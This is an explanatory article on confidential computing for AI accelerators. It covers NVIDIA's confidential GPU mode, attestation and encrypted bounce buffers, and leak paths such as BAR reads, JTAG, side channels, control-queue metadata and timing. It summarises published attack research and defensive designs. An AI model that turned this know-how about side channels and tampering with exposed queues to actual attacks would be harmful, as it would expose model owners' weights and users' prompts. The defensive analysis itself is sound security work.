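# How AI accelerators can leak confidential memory: host access, debug features, side channels and sideloaded code

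## What an AI accelerator holds and who might read it

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), a neural processing unit (NPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). While a model runs, the accelerator's memory holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), users' prompts and the model's answers, all in readable form. The machine often belongs to a cloud company rather than to the owner of the model or the data, and other customers may be running programs on it at the same time. The cloud company, another customer or an intruder who has taken over either one's systems might try to read that memory.

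### Why the data has to be readable

Inference, the running of a trained model on new input, consists largely of matrix multiplication. The chip multiplies input values by weights, layer after layer, to produce an output. In their white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, point out that these operations need direct access to every input and every weight, and yield direct access to the output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for doing arithmetic on values without decrypting them, but the two companies judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

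Besides weights and prompts, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists activations and the KV cache as sensitive. Activations are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The KV cache stores results for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Both derive from the user's prompt, so a thief who didn't get the prompt itself could still learn about it from them.

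Companies have long encrypted data at rest (on disk) and in transit (on the network). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the largest maker of AI accelerators, identifies data in use as the part that remained at risk. Disk and network encryption protect against someone who steals the disk or taps the cable, but not once the server has decrypted the data to compute on it. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud clusters, notes that the working set stays in the GPU's memory for the lifetime of the process. The weights of a model that serves requests around the clock are therefore exposed the whole time.

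### The parts of the machine

The accelerator plugs into an ordinary computer, the host. The host's CPU runs the operating system and, in a cloud, a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Data travels from the CPU to the accelerator over the PCIe bus, the standard internal connection for add-on devices. Laboratories routinely debug new chips with PCIe analysers, which can also record everything that crosses the connector, so security engineers treat the bus as untrusted.

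A driver turns a program's requests into commands for the accelerator and manages the accelerator's memory. It runs on the CPU, inside the operating system of either the host or a virtual machine. The accelerator's own memory is at the other end of the bus, in the same package as its processor. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The compute units read weights and inputs from this memory and write results back. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, distinguish discrete GPUs like the H100 from integrated GPUs, which are common in phones and laptops and have no memory of their own, so they share main memory with the CPU.

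The small control processors embedded in the accelerator are less familiar. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced their roles in the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. When the chip starts, one processor checks the signatures on firmware, the low-level software that the control processors run. Another manages the GPU's resources, and a third signs reports about the chip's state and erases memory after use. NVIDIA documents little of this, so Gu and colleagues had to infer it from patents and intercepted traffic. The control processors set up the rules for who can reach the memory, so an attacker who controlled their firmware could change those rules.

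Bulk data moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes the host's main memory itself, without the CPU copying each piece. A unit called the IOMMU restricts which addresses a device may reach. Because the hypervisor configures the IOMMU, it protects tenants (customers sharing the machine) from one another's devices but does little to protect them from a hostile hypervisor.

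### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose code and data even the host should be unable to read or alter. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require that breakpoints, traces, counters and other debugging features be disabled inside a TEE.

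A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a CPU's TEE. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. The CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever a CVM writes to its private memory, using a temporary key unique to that CVM. Customers can move an entire system into the TEE without splitting their application into trusted and untrusted parts. The drawback is that the TEE then also contains the guest operating system, with all its services and bugs.

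The CVM's protection covers only the CPU and its private memory. Ordinary devices cannot reach that memory by DMA, so data must leave it to get to an accelerator. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection across the bus to the accelerator.

Attestation lets an outsider check such an arrangement before trusting it with secrets. The chip produces a signed report of its identity, its firmware and its settings. In the scheme that NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes, the signing key goes into the silicon at manufacture, a verification service compares the signed evidence with known-good values, and only then does the customer send the keys that decrypt the model. (AI governance has a wider use of the word: RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance or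 fairness. A chip's report covers nothing of that kind.)

### The hostile host and the hostile co-tenant

A hostile host is an attacker who controls the computer around the accelerator. This may be a dishonest administrator, a cloud company that the customer prefers not to trust, or an intruder who has broken into either one's systems. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, in which the attacker controls the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, and can read the host's memory. The attacker can also watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, reassign the GPU to another virtual machine, or remove it from its slot. Another route is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's motherboard that technicians use for remote maintenance through its own network connection.

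Without confidential mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory through its base address registers (BARs), which map parts of the device into the CPU's address space. This access is part of how the machine normally works, so a customer who rents an ordinary GPU has to trust the provider not to misuse it.

A hostile co-tenant, another customer or program on the same hardware, starts with much less access. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, assume such an attacker on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU. The attacker has a container (an isolated software environment) and a slice of the GPU created by multi-instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's system for dividing one chip into partitions with separate compute and memory. They have no administrator rights, but they can run their own code and share the driver and some of the chip's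 circuitry with the victim. They can also study identical hardware beforehand.

Confidential mode is designed to protect against the host. It also largely removes the threat from co-tenants, because in the configurations that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the provider assigns whole GPUs to a single CVM. Co-tenants are mainly a danger on GPUs that providers divide up to save money. A co-tenant can also gain the host's access by exploiting a hypervisor flaw that lets a program escape from its virtual machine.

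### Four kinds of flaw

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name four ways an accelerator's isolation can fail: an attacker can read confidential memory through the CPU, enable debugging features, use a side channel, or sideload additional programs onto the accelerator.

The most direct way to read an accelerator's memory is through the CPU. The BAR access just described is the clearest example, because the administrator requests the contents of an address and receives them with no program running on the accelerator. On a GPU in confidential mode that request should fail, and any path that lets it succeed is a flaw of this kind.

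Engineers deliberately build debugging access into chips. JTAG, a standard test connection on electronic components, lets a technician examine a chip from outside. An attacker who uses JTAG may get the same bytes as one who reads memory through the CPU, but blocking the CPU's route to memory does not close the test port. NVIDIA disables JTAG in confidential mode.

A side-channel attacker infers a secret from by-products of the computation, such as timing, contention for a shared resource or power consumption, without reading any protected data. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues had a spy program repeatedly trigger the movement of its own data from CPU memory to GPU memory and time each move. The victim's activity delayed the driver that both programs shared, and from these delays they estimated the length of the text a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens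 (a token is a word or part of one). When two programs cooperate to pass data this way, they are using a covert channel.

Sideloading means running code on the accelerator that the owner of the data never authorised. A sideloaded program can read the victim's memory directly, whereas the spy program on the GH200 was allowed to run in its own partition and could only observe the victim from there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a planned defence in which a small trusted loader passes programs to the accelerator only if they are signed by the company's build server, which requires review by several engineers.

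These categories overlap in places. A performance counter is a register that counts events such as memory reads. It exists for tuning, so it belongs with the debugging features, but an attacker who reads one must draw inferences from the counts, as with a side channel. Writers also use the terms differently. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss the baseboard management controller under side-channel attacks, although it gives a technician direct access to the system and requires no inference.

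Leftover data is one of two well-studied problems that the list does not name. When a program gives up memory, its bytes remain until something overwrites them, and the next program to receive that memory may find them. Wang and Oswald observe that GPUs have historically lacked the safeguards that make this hard on CPUs. Leftover data fits best with direct reading because the attacker obtains the actual contents, although the reader is usually not the CPU but a later or neighbouring program on the accelerator.

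The other is the bit flip, in which an attacker makes a stored 0 become a 1 or the reverse. Wang and Oswald classify deliberately caused errors as fault injection, separate from side channels. A flipped bit reveals nothing by itself, but if it lies in the tables that record which program may use which memory, it can let a program directly read memory it should not have access to.

### Whose flaw it is

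Pattern Labs and Anthropic also divide risks by origin. Systemic risks are inherent in the components an inference service relies on, such as the accelerator's hardware, firmware and driver. Introduced risks come from how the service is designed, built or configured, and would exist even if every component were sound.

The same leak can come from a systemic flaw or an introduced one. For example, an attacker might read performance counters while a confidential model is running. If the chip was supposed to block access to the counters and failed, the flaw is systemic and the vendor has to fix it. If the operator never turned the protection on, the flaw is introduced. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to deal with systemic flaws by watching for disclosures and installing patches promptly. For introduced flaws, they recommend security reviews, layered defences and hiring people to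 attack the system. A systemic flaw arguably becomes an introduced one when the operator fails to install a published patch.

Vendors and researchers sometimes disagree about whether a finding is a security issue. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider their result one, partly because untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between CPU and GPU in the GH200. By that reasoning, a cloud provider that puts strangers on one GH200 is responsible for the problem. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared link. MIG exists to isolate tenants, so it is hard to hold the operator solely responsible.

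### Why AI developers care about weights

A stolen prompt harms one user, but a thief who steals the weights can run or modify the model on other hardware, beyond the developer's controls. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* introduces a report, written with the research institute RAND, that identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security against thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that puts both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Those ratings cover every digital or physical route to the weights, so they don't measure accelerator security specifically.

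For levels 4 and 5, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, and says the TEEs should resist physical attack. Current products only partly meet that condition. NVIDIA aims to protect against basic physical attacks, such as tapping the PCIe bus, but not against sophisticated ones. Availability is also a problem. Anthropic said one reason for its loader was that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing yet, and that it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor in the meantime.

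## How a confidential GPU keeps the host out of its memory

### What the host can read on an ordinary GPU

Each BAR on an ordinary GPU covers a range of the CPU's physical addresses, which the server's firmware assigns at startup. When a program on the host reads an address in that range, the request crosses the bus and the GPU returns the contents of a register or part of its memory. On an H100, BAR0 is a 16-megabyte window onto the control registers, which set and report how the GPU operates. Other BARs, including BAR2, give access to the GPU's memory. Renting a whole GPU inside a private virtual machine doesn't keep administrators out, because the hypervisor still controls the physical machine and can reach the same addresses.

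The GPU's page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical addresses and keep one program out of another's data, but the driver writes those tables. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, the kernel-mode driver (the part that runs inside the operating system) has arbitrary access to GPU memory. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system also controls that driver.

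The host can also copy the weights before they reach the GPU, because they pass in readable form through the server's main memory and then over the PCIe bus. A CVM protects the main memory, and confidential mode has to protect the bus and the GPU's own memory.

### Origins in video copy protection

NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature that protects films. When a GPU plays a protected Hollywood movie, it keeps the decoded frames in a video protected region of memory. If an engine (a specialised unit of the chip) reads from that region and then tries to write outside it, the hardware raises a fault. The one exception is a secured display engine, which can send the picture to a screen. The computer's owner can therefore watch the film but can't save the frames.

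The Ampere generation of GPUs, which preceded the H100's Hopper generation, had enough of these mechanisms to support a partial version called Ampere Protected Memory. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, could read the protected area and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote there. Any other engine that tried to do this faulted. This kept data secret, but an attacker could still read the code and tamper with both code and data. NVIDIA and Microsoft offered Ampere Protected Memory to selected Azure customers as a preview.

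A full version needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development. The H100 became the first GPU with a complete confidential mode, which entered early access in July 2023.

### Switching the mode on

The host turns on the protection, even though the customer doesn't trust it. According to NVIDIA's launch description of the H100's confidential mode, the host changes a setting that persists when the power is off, then resets the GPU. During the reset, the GPU's firmware erases its memory and internal state, sets up the firewall, and only then enables the PCIe connection. The host can therefore never reach the memory while it contains a tenant's data. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the attestation report would show this, and a customer who checked it would not send any secrets.

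Next, the tenant's driver, which runs inside the CVM, performs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the GPU. This standard method lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone is listening to everything they send. Both sides derive their encryption keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100, each for a particular kind of traffic. The GPU accepts the tenant's programs only after attestation succeeds.

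When the tenant leaves, the host resets the GPU again, which destroys the keys, and the firmware erases the memory before the next tenant arrives. If the tenant's driver stops unexpectedly, the GPU needs the same reset before it can start a new session, so an attacker can't crash the driver and then reconnect to a GPU that still holds the tenant's data.

### The protected region and its firewalls

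The compute protected region (CPR) takes up most of the GPU's memory. It holds weights, prompts and activations in plaintext while the GPU works on them. Other devices can freely access the small part of the memory outside the CPR.

A PCIe firewall stops the CPU from reading or writing any of the CPR. The part of the firewall that handles registers, the BAR0 decoupler, leaves the host a limited set for managing the GPU and hides the rest. An NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs from the CPR in the same way.

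GPUDirect RDMA normally lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without involving the CPU, but it doesn't work in confidential mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Data going from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another has to pass through both CPUs instead.

The firewalls only control access from outside, so the GPU also uses the rule taken from film protection to control what can leave. Once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, it faults if it tries to access memory outside the CPR. Without this rule, a program on the GPU could copy the weights into unprotected memory, where the host could read them. The rule also covers the tenant's own programs, so an ordinary bug in one of them can't leak plaintext this way.

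Large models need several GPUs that constantly exchange partial results, but NVIDIA's first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM. A later mode for Hopper servers, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a machine to a single CVM but leaves the NVLink traffic among them unencrypted. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes this as fencing the GPUs off as a group. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left out the encryption for speed. Someone who tapped the NVLink connections or their switches could read the traffic. NVIDIA closed this gap in the Blackwell generation.

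### Copy engines and bounce buffers

Tenants' programs move data into and out of the CPR through the copy engines, which transfer blocks of data between memories. No other engine open to those programs can cross the CPR's edge. The copy engines' hardware encrypts everything they carry out and decrypts everything they bring in. Each of an H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one for each direction of operating system traffic and one for each direction of traffic from ordinary programs. These are 32 of the 44 keys.

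The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). If the same key and IV encrypted two messages, an eavesdropper could combine the ciphertexts to cancel the stream and learn how the messages differ. Each side therefore increases the IV after every message, and Nertney and Mandakolathur report that NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the IVs run out.

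AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and the whole ciphertext. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two don't match, so an attacker on the bus can't alter a block of weights unnoticed. The receiver also keeps its own count of IVs. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, the count has advanced and the tag no longer matches.

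Since the GPU can't reach the CVM's private memory, the two exchange data through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that the CVM has marked as shared. The host can also read these buffers, so the sender has to encrypt the data first.

### The path of one block of weights

Suppose a customer loads a model into an H100 in confidential mode. A block of its weights goes through these stages:

1. The weights arrive from disk or the network in encrypted form. Software in the CVM decrypts them into its private memory.
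2. The customer's program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing, to copy a block to the GPU. The CUDA driver encrypts the block on the CPU, using a copy engine's key for inbound data, and calculates the tag.
3. The driver places the ciphertext and tag in a bounce buffer. A host administrator who reads the buffer, or an analyser on the PCIe bus, gets only ciphertext.
4. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into the CPR.
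5. The compute engines read the weights from the CPR whenever the model needs them.

The model's answers take the same route in reverse, with a different key.

Part of this account is inferred, because the CUDA driver is closed source and Gu and colleagues could not follow a block of user data all the way through it. They intercepted the driver's calls to OpenSSL, a public encryption library, saw the driver fetch the copy engines' keys, and inferred that large transfers follow the path above. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* adds a direct measurement on the newer B200. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CPU, a probe on OpenSSL recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. The calls averaged about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. This is good evidence that bulk data crosses in encrypted form, though neither study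 could observe the decryption inside the GPU.

Besides weights and prompts, the driver encrypts most commands to the GPU, although some of the metadata around them stays in plain view.

### The register scan

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, also tested how much the BAR0 decoupler hides. They wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads all of BAR0 on an H100, four bytes at a time from the first address. BAR0 covers 16 megabytes, so a full pass takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran the program with confidential mode off and then on, and sorted the results into non-zero values, zeros and error codes.

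| Reply to a BAR0 read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of four-byte fields that gave the host a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The decoupler also hides the layout of the registers. With the mode off, an attacker can learn from error codes which addresses are invalid or forbidden. Turning it on makes almost every address return zero, so the attacker can't tell a protected register from an empty address.

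A register that the host can still read, but that held zero during the scan, looks the same as a hidden one, so the true number of readable registers could be higher than 1,042. The scan also doesn't show whether a value changes with the tenant's work. The host could learn how busy the model was from a register whose value rose with each request, whereas a constant version number would be harmless.

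The scan did not test writes. Some registers may ignore reads but accept commands, and a command that changed the GPU's settings could matter more than anything the host might read. The host keeps some control, because it switches confidential mode on and off through PCIe commands. That should be safe, since the change needs a reset and the reset erases the memory. Outsiders can't check whether every other command is also safe.

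NVIDIA does not publish full documentation of its registers, and its open-source driver and tools refer to only a few of them. Gu and colleagues asked the company what the exposed registers are for and why the host needs them. They did identify the purpose of one set. When a program on the GPU makes an invalid memory access, the firmware logs the fault in a buffer and moves a pointer forward. NVIDIA reused this existing set of registers in BAR0 to pass the pointer to the driver, and the host can read it too. This reveals that a fault occurred but not what the program was doing. Faults are rare, so the researchers rated the risk as low.

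This example doesn't expose any weights or prompts, and the scan found no register that does. But the pointer was in registers built for another purpose, so even someone who knew the original function of every register could miss a leak introduced by a later driver or firmware release. The test covered one GPU model, and the results may not apply to newer chips or firmware.

### Why the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted

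The CPU blocks access to a CVM's private memory and also encrypts it, so someone who taps the memory chips directly gets ciphertext. The H100 blocks access to the CPR but leaves its contents in plaintext.

NVIDIA's reason is the location of the memory. A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. An attacker can fit an interposer, a device that goes between a module and its slot and records the signals. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, so there is no slot and the wiring between them stays inside the package. NVIDIA considers this secure against everyday physical attack tools.

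An attacker with a well-equipped laboratory could try to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA doesn't aim to stop sophisticated attacks like this one. Gu and colleagues note that the dense layers of a modern package make the attempt difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That would discourage a thief with one stolen GPU more than a state that can buy several and practise.

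Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU's compute engines read weights at full speed. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models inside CPU-based TEEs and identified memory encryption as a major source of the slowdown. Because CPU-based TEEs encrypt memory, the researchers regard them as stricter than confidential GPUs and suggest them for small models with the highest security requirements.

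The choice also affects software attacks. If a flaw in the firewall let the host read the CPR, the host would get usable weights. Encrypting the memory chips might not prevent this, because a controller that decrypts data for every request it accepts would also decrypt it for the attacker. Encryption would help against someone who reads the chips without going through the controller.

### What the protection costs

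Confidential mode barely slows calculation inside the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed. Almost all the slowdown comes from communication between the CVM and the GPU.

At launch, NVIDIA put the speed of the protected link at roughly 4 GB/s, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. Filling an H100's 80 GB of memory at that rate takes 20 seconds. Newer measurements on Blackwell GPUs are somewhat better but vary with the method:

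| Source | GPU | Type of transfer to the GPU | Normal | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Large blocks, one CPU thread | not given | 10.2 GB/s |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | Separate comparison of the two modes | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | From pinned memory | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
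| Verma and Drean | B300 | From pageable memory | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |

The operating system locks pinned memory in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Programmers normally prefer it for speed. In confidential mode the GPU can't fetch from private memory, and ordinary pageable memory is faster.

More CPU threads don't solve the problem. On the B200, only about one core's worth of encryption runs at a time for each GPU, and with 16 threads the inbound speed dropped to 5.4 GB/s.

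A slow link is most noticeable when a model starts up. Yin and Wang found that loading a model took 34 times as long in confidential mode. Once the weights are in the GPU, only a few kilobytes cross the link for each token of an answer, so the number of crossings matters more than the amount of data.

To run a model, the CPU tells the GPU to execute many small programs called kernels. On the B200, sending each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. In one test, vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, sent about 185 commands per step of text generation. At about 12 extra microseconds each, these add roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Output fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179 in confidential mode. Operators can reduce this delay by recording a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the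 GPU replays on a single instruction. In a simplified test, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The other large loss comes from the GPU waiting for work. After each token, the GPU sends its result back to the CPU. Normally the CPU can prepare the next step during this small copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program that schedules the GPU's work, so the GPU sits idle. This reduced output by 34% to 39% on a B200 running unmodified SGLang, another serving program. On a single GPU, a patch that moved the copy to a separate thread, combined with full use of CUDA graphs, brought the loss below 1%.

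Published figures for the overall performance loss disagree, largely because of differences in software. NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance, and the B200 study found a loss of 1% to 3% for well-configured systems. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27%. These sources have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the chips and the other two teams work for companies that sell confidential computing. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a loss of 4% to 8% with a small model, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more text at once.

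Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, got a less favourable result at Mozilla. In their test at a fixed rate of requests, output fell 15% with one model (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second) and 17% with a larger one (from 994 to 820). The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower number. Users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues did not measure the PCIe transfers separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of the delay came from the link.

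Confidential mode slows training more than well-tuned inference, because groups of GPUs exchange data throughout training. In the B200 study's recommended configurations, training steps on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18% to 32% across Hopper and Blackwell systems.

These performance losses affect security because confidential mode is optional. A provider with unmodified serving software may lose a third of its output by turning the mode on, so it has a strong financial reason to leave it off.

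## What the host still learns from the encrypted link

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but the host can still see when the CVM sends one, how long it is and where it stands in a queue. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, apart from a fixed-length tag. Because the IV changes, two copies of the same prompt produce unrelated ciphertexts of the same length. Messages wait in bounce buffers that the host can read at any time, so the host can also track their order of arrival and how quickly the GPU collects them.

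Traffic analysis means inferring secrets from features of encrypted traffic such as the size and timing of transfers. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss remote maintenance, the JTAG test port and performance counters as possible side channels, but not the size or timing of transfers.

### From reading the bus to measuring it

Before confidential GPUs existed, an attacker with access to the bus could read the contents of the traffic. Gu and colleagues cite two attacks, DeepSniffer (2020) and Hermes (2021), that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on the memory and PCIe buses. Hermes reported copies as accurate as the originals. Encryption makes such attacks harder because the weights no longer cross the bus in readable form.

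Other researchers had already shown that timing could leak information about encrypted input. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who controls the operating system and can see when each program on the GPU starts and finishes. They recorded these times while a model classified photographs, then trained a second model to guess the subject of a photograph from the times alone. It distinguished two classes of image with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell as they added classes but stayed above chance. No vendor had yet built a GPU with a TEE, so the experiment did not test how well NVIDIA's later design hides timing.

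A year later, *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2021) assumed that the accelerator encrypted both its data and the memory addresses it requested. The attacker could see only how many bytes the accelerator fetched over time. The accelerator was too small to hold a whole model, so it fetched weights in blocks as each layer needed them. Layers of different shapes produced different patterns of memory traffic.

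The researchers built an open NPU design on a reprogrammable chip and added a counter of bytes read, which they sampled 250,000 times a second. Across six image-recognition models, their software found 73.9% of the boundaries between layers. When they supplied the correct boundaries, which a real attacker would not have, it identified the type and dimensions of 95.3% of layers, compared with 82.6% when it used only each layer's duration. On ResNet-50, the deepest model, only a third of the boundaries the software reported were correct.

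Knowing a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) helps an attacker who can also send the model questions and train a copy on the answers, though it does not reveal the model's weights.

The result doesn't transfer directly to an H100, which loads a model's weights once and keeps them in the CPR, so the PCIe link carries no layer-by-layer pattern of weights. That pattern would appear if the operator kept some of the weights in CPU memory and sent them to the GPU as needed, as operators sometimes do when a model is too large for the GPU. Even with a single load, a host could estimate the total size of the weights by counting the buffer-sized pieces in which the driver sends bulk data. For a publicly available model, the size might be enough to narrow down which one it is.

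### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues examined how an H100 exchanges data with a CVM on an AMD processor. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log messages before encryption, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile host would see. They identified six paths, several of which involve the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, or SEC2, the security processor.

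| Path | What the researchers observed | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, but plaintext headers, addresses and queue pointers | Confirmed leak; the host might also disrupt the order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | 4,096-byte transfers take visibly longer than small ones | Potential leak of transfer size |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted reports, but the host can see a pointer move | Low risk, because faults are rare |
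| Unified virtual memory | Most queues protected, but SEC2's queue, pointer and completion signals exposed | Confirmed leak; partial risk to integrity |
| Memory scrubbing (erasure) | Signed but unencrypted commands; unprotected completion signals | The host can watch erasures and might forge signals |
| CUDA | The driver obtains encryption keys; the rest is closed source | Unknown |

The copy engines have 32 of the 44 session keys. The GSP has six, for commands, memory transfers and fault reports, and SEC2 has six, for encrypting or signing what the CPU sends it. The number of keys is a poor guide to how much leaks, because a key protects only the data that the software encrypts or signs with it.

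### The control channel

The driver puts commands for the GSP in a queue in shared memory, and the GSP answers through a second queue. Before sending a command, the driver encrypts its contents but leaves the header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue elements the command occupies. A plaintext table lists the address of every part of both queues, and the host can find it by scanning memory for its recognisable layout. Read and write pointers, also in plaintext, show which element each side will handle next.

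A host can therefore follow when the driver sends commands and when the GSP answers. According to Gu and colleagues, it can also infer a command's type with high accuracy if the command occupies more than one element, though they give no figure. They used definitions from NVIDIA's software development kit to decode 1,588 command types and label the commands in their own log. A host never sees the decrypted commands, so it may not be able to recognise all 1,588. The commands manage the GPU, so even a correct guess would not directly reveal a prompt or a weight.

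The host can also write to this memory, and it might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. The researchers inferred this from the layout of the queues and describe no test in which changing a pointer altered what the GPU did. The encryption might defeat some of these changes, because a repeated command would fail its tag check if the GSP keeps its own count of IVs, as the copy engines do.

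### Timing, erasure and exposed queues

In confidential mode the driver can't reach the CPR through the BARs, so it sends the GSP requests to move data for it. Gu and colleagues logged all 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one CVM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes of 8 to 4,096 bytes each. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time because the fixed overhead of the request dominated, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer.

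An observer could tell a large transfer from a small one, but could not measure the exact size. The researchers took their timings inside the driver, which an attacker on the host can't do, but they infer that the host could get similar timings by watching requests and replies in the control queue. They did not recover any secret from these timings.

Unified virtual memory is NVIDIA's system for moving data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. In confidential mode, SEC2 first sets up 16 pairs of protected channels, which then carry the work. Their queues are inside the CPR, and the driver encrypts the commands it sends to them. The channel to SEC2 has weaker protection because its queue, the pointer into that queue and the signals that report completed work are in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. A host could try to point SEC2 at its own list of commands, but SEC2 checks the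 signature on each command and should reject a forgery.

SEC2 also erases memory that a program has given up. The driver signs the erase commands, so the host can't change them, but it can still read them and learn when the tenant frees memory. The driver splits large erasures into smaller blocks, and SEC2 signals the end of each one with a signal that the host can see and could alter. A false signal might lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is, although the researchers don't report trying this.

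SEC2's signals are unprotected because it can decrypt but can't encrypt. All six of its keys are for decrypting messages from the CPU. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way.

The CUDA path matters most for AI because it carries the customer's weights, prompts and programs. The researchers couldn't assess it because the driver is closed source. They suggest that SEC2 might fetch small items, such as the settings for launching a program, but couldn't confirm this. If the driver leaves the headers of its CUDA queues in plaintext, as it does on the control channel, the host could learn much more about the customer's work. There is no public evidence that it does, but no public specification rules it out.

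### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the control channel's headers and pointers along with its contents, encrypting the exposed parts of SEC2's queue, and protecting erasures more strongly. The completion signals are harder to fix because SEC2 can't encrypt, so NVIDIA may have to route them through another engine or change the hardware.

Two suggested ways to hide the size of memory transfers are constant-time handling and random delays. With constant-time handling, every request takes the same time, so timing no longer reveals size, but small requests become as slow as large ones. Random delays add less overhead, but an attacker who sees the same operation many times can average them out.

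The researchers disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply. According to the paper, newer drivers reserve two keys for erasures, while older ones reused a more general key. The driver uses one for signing and doesn't yet use the other, which the researchers think NVIDIA may intend for encrypting the erase commands.

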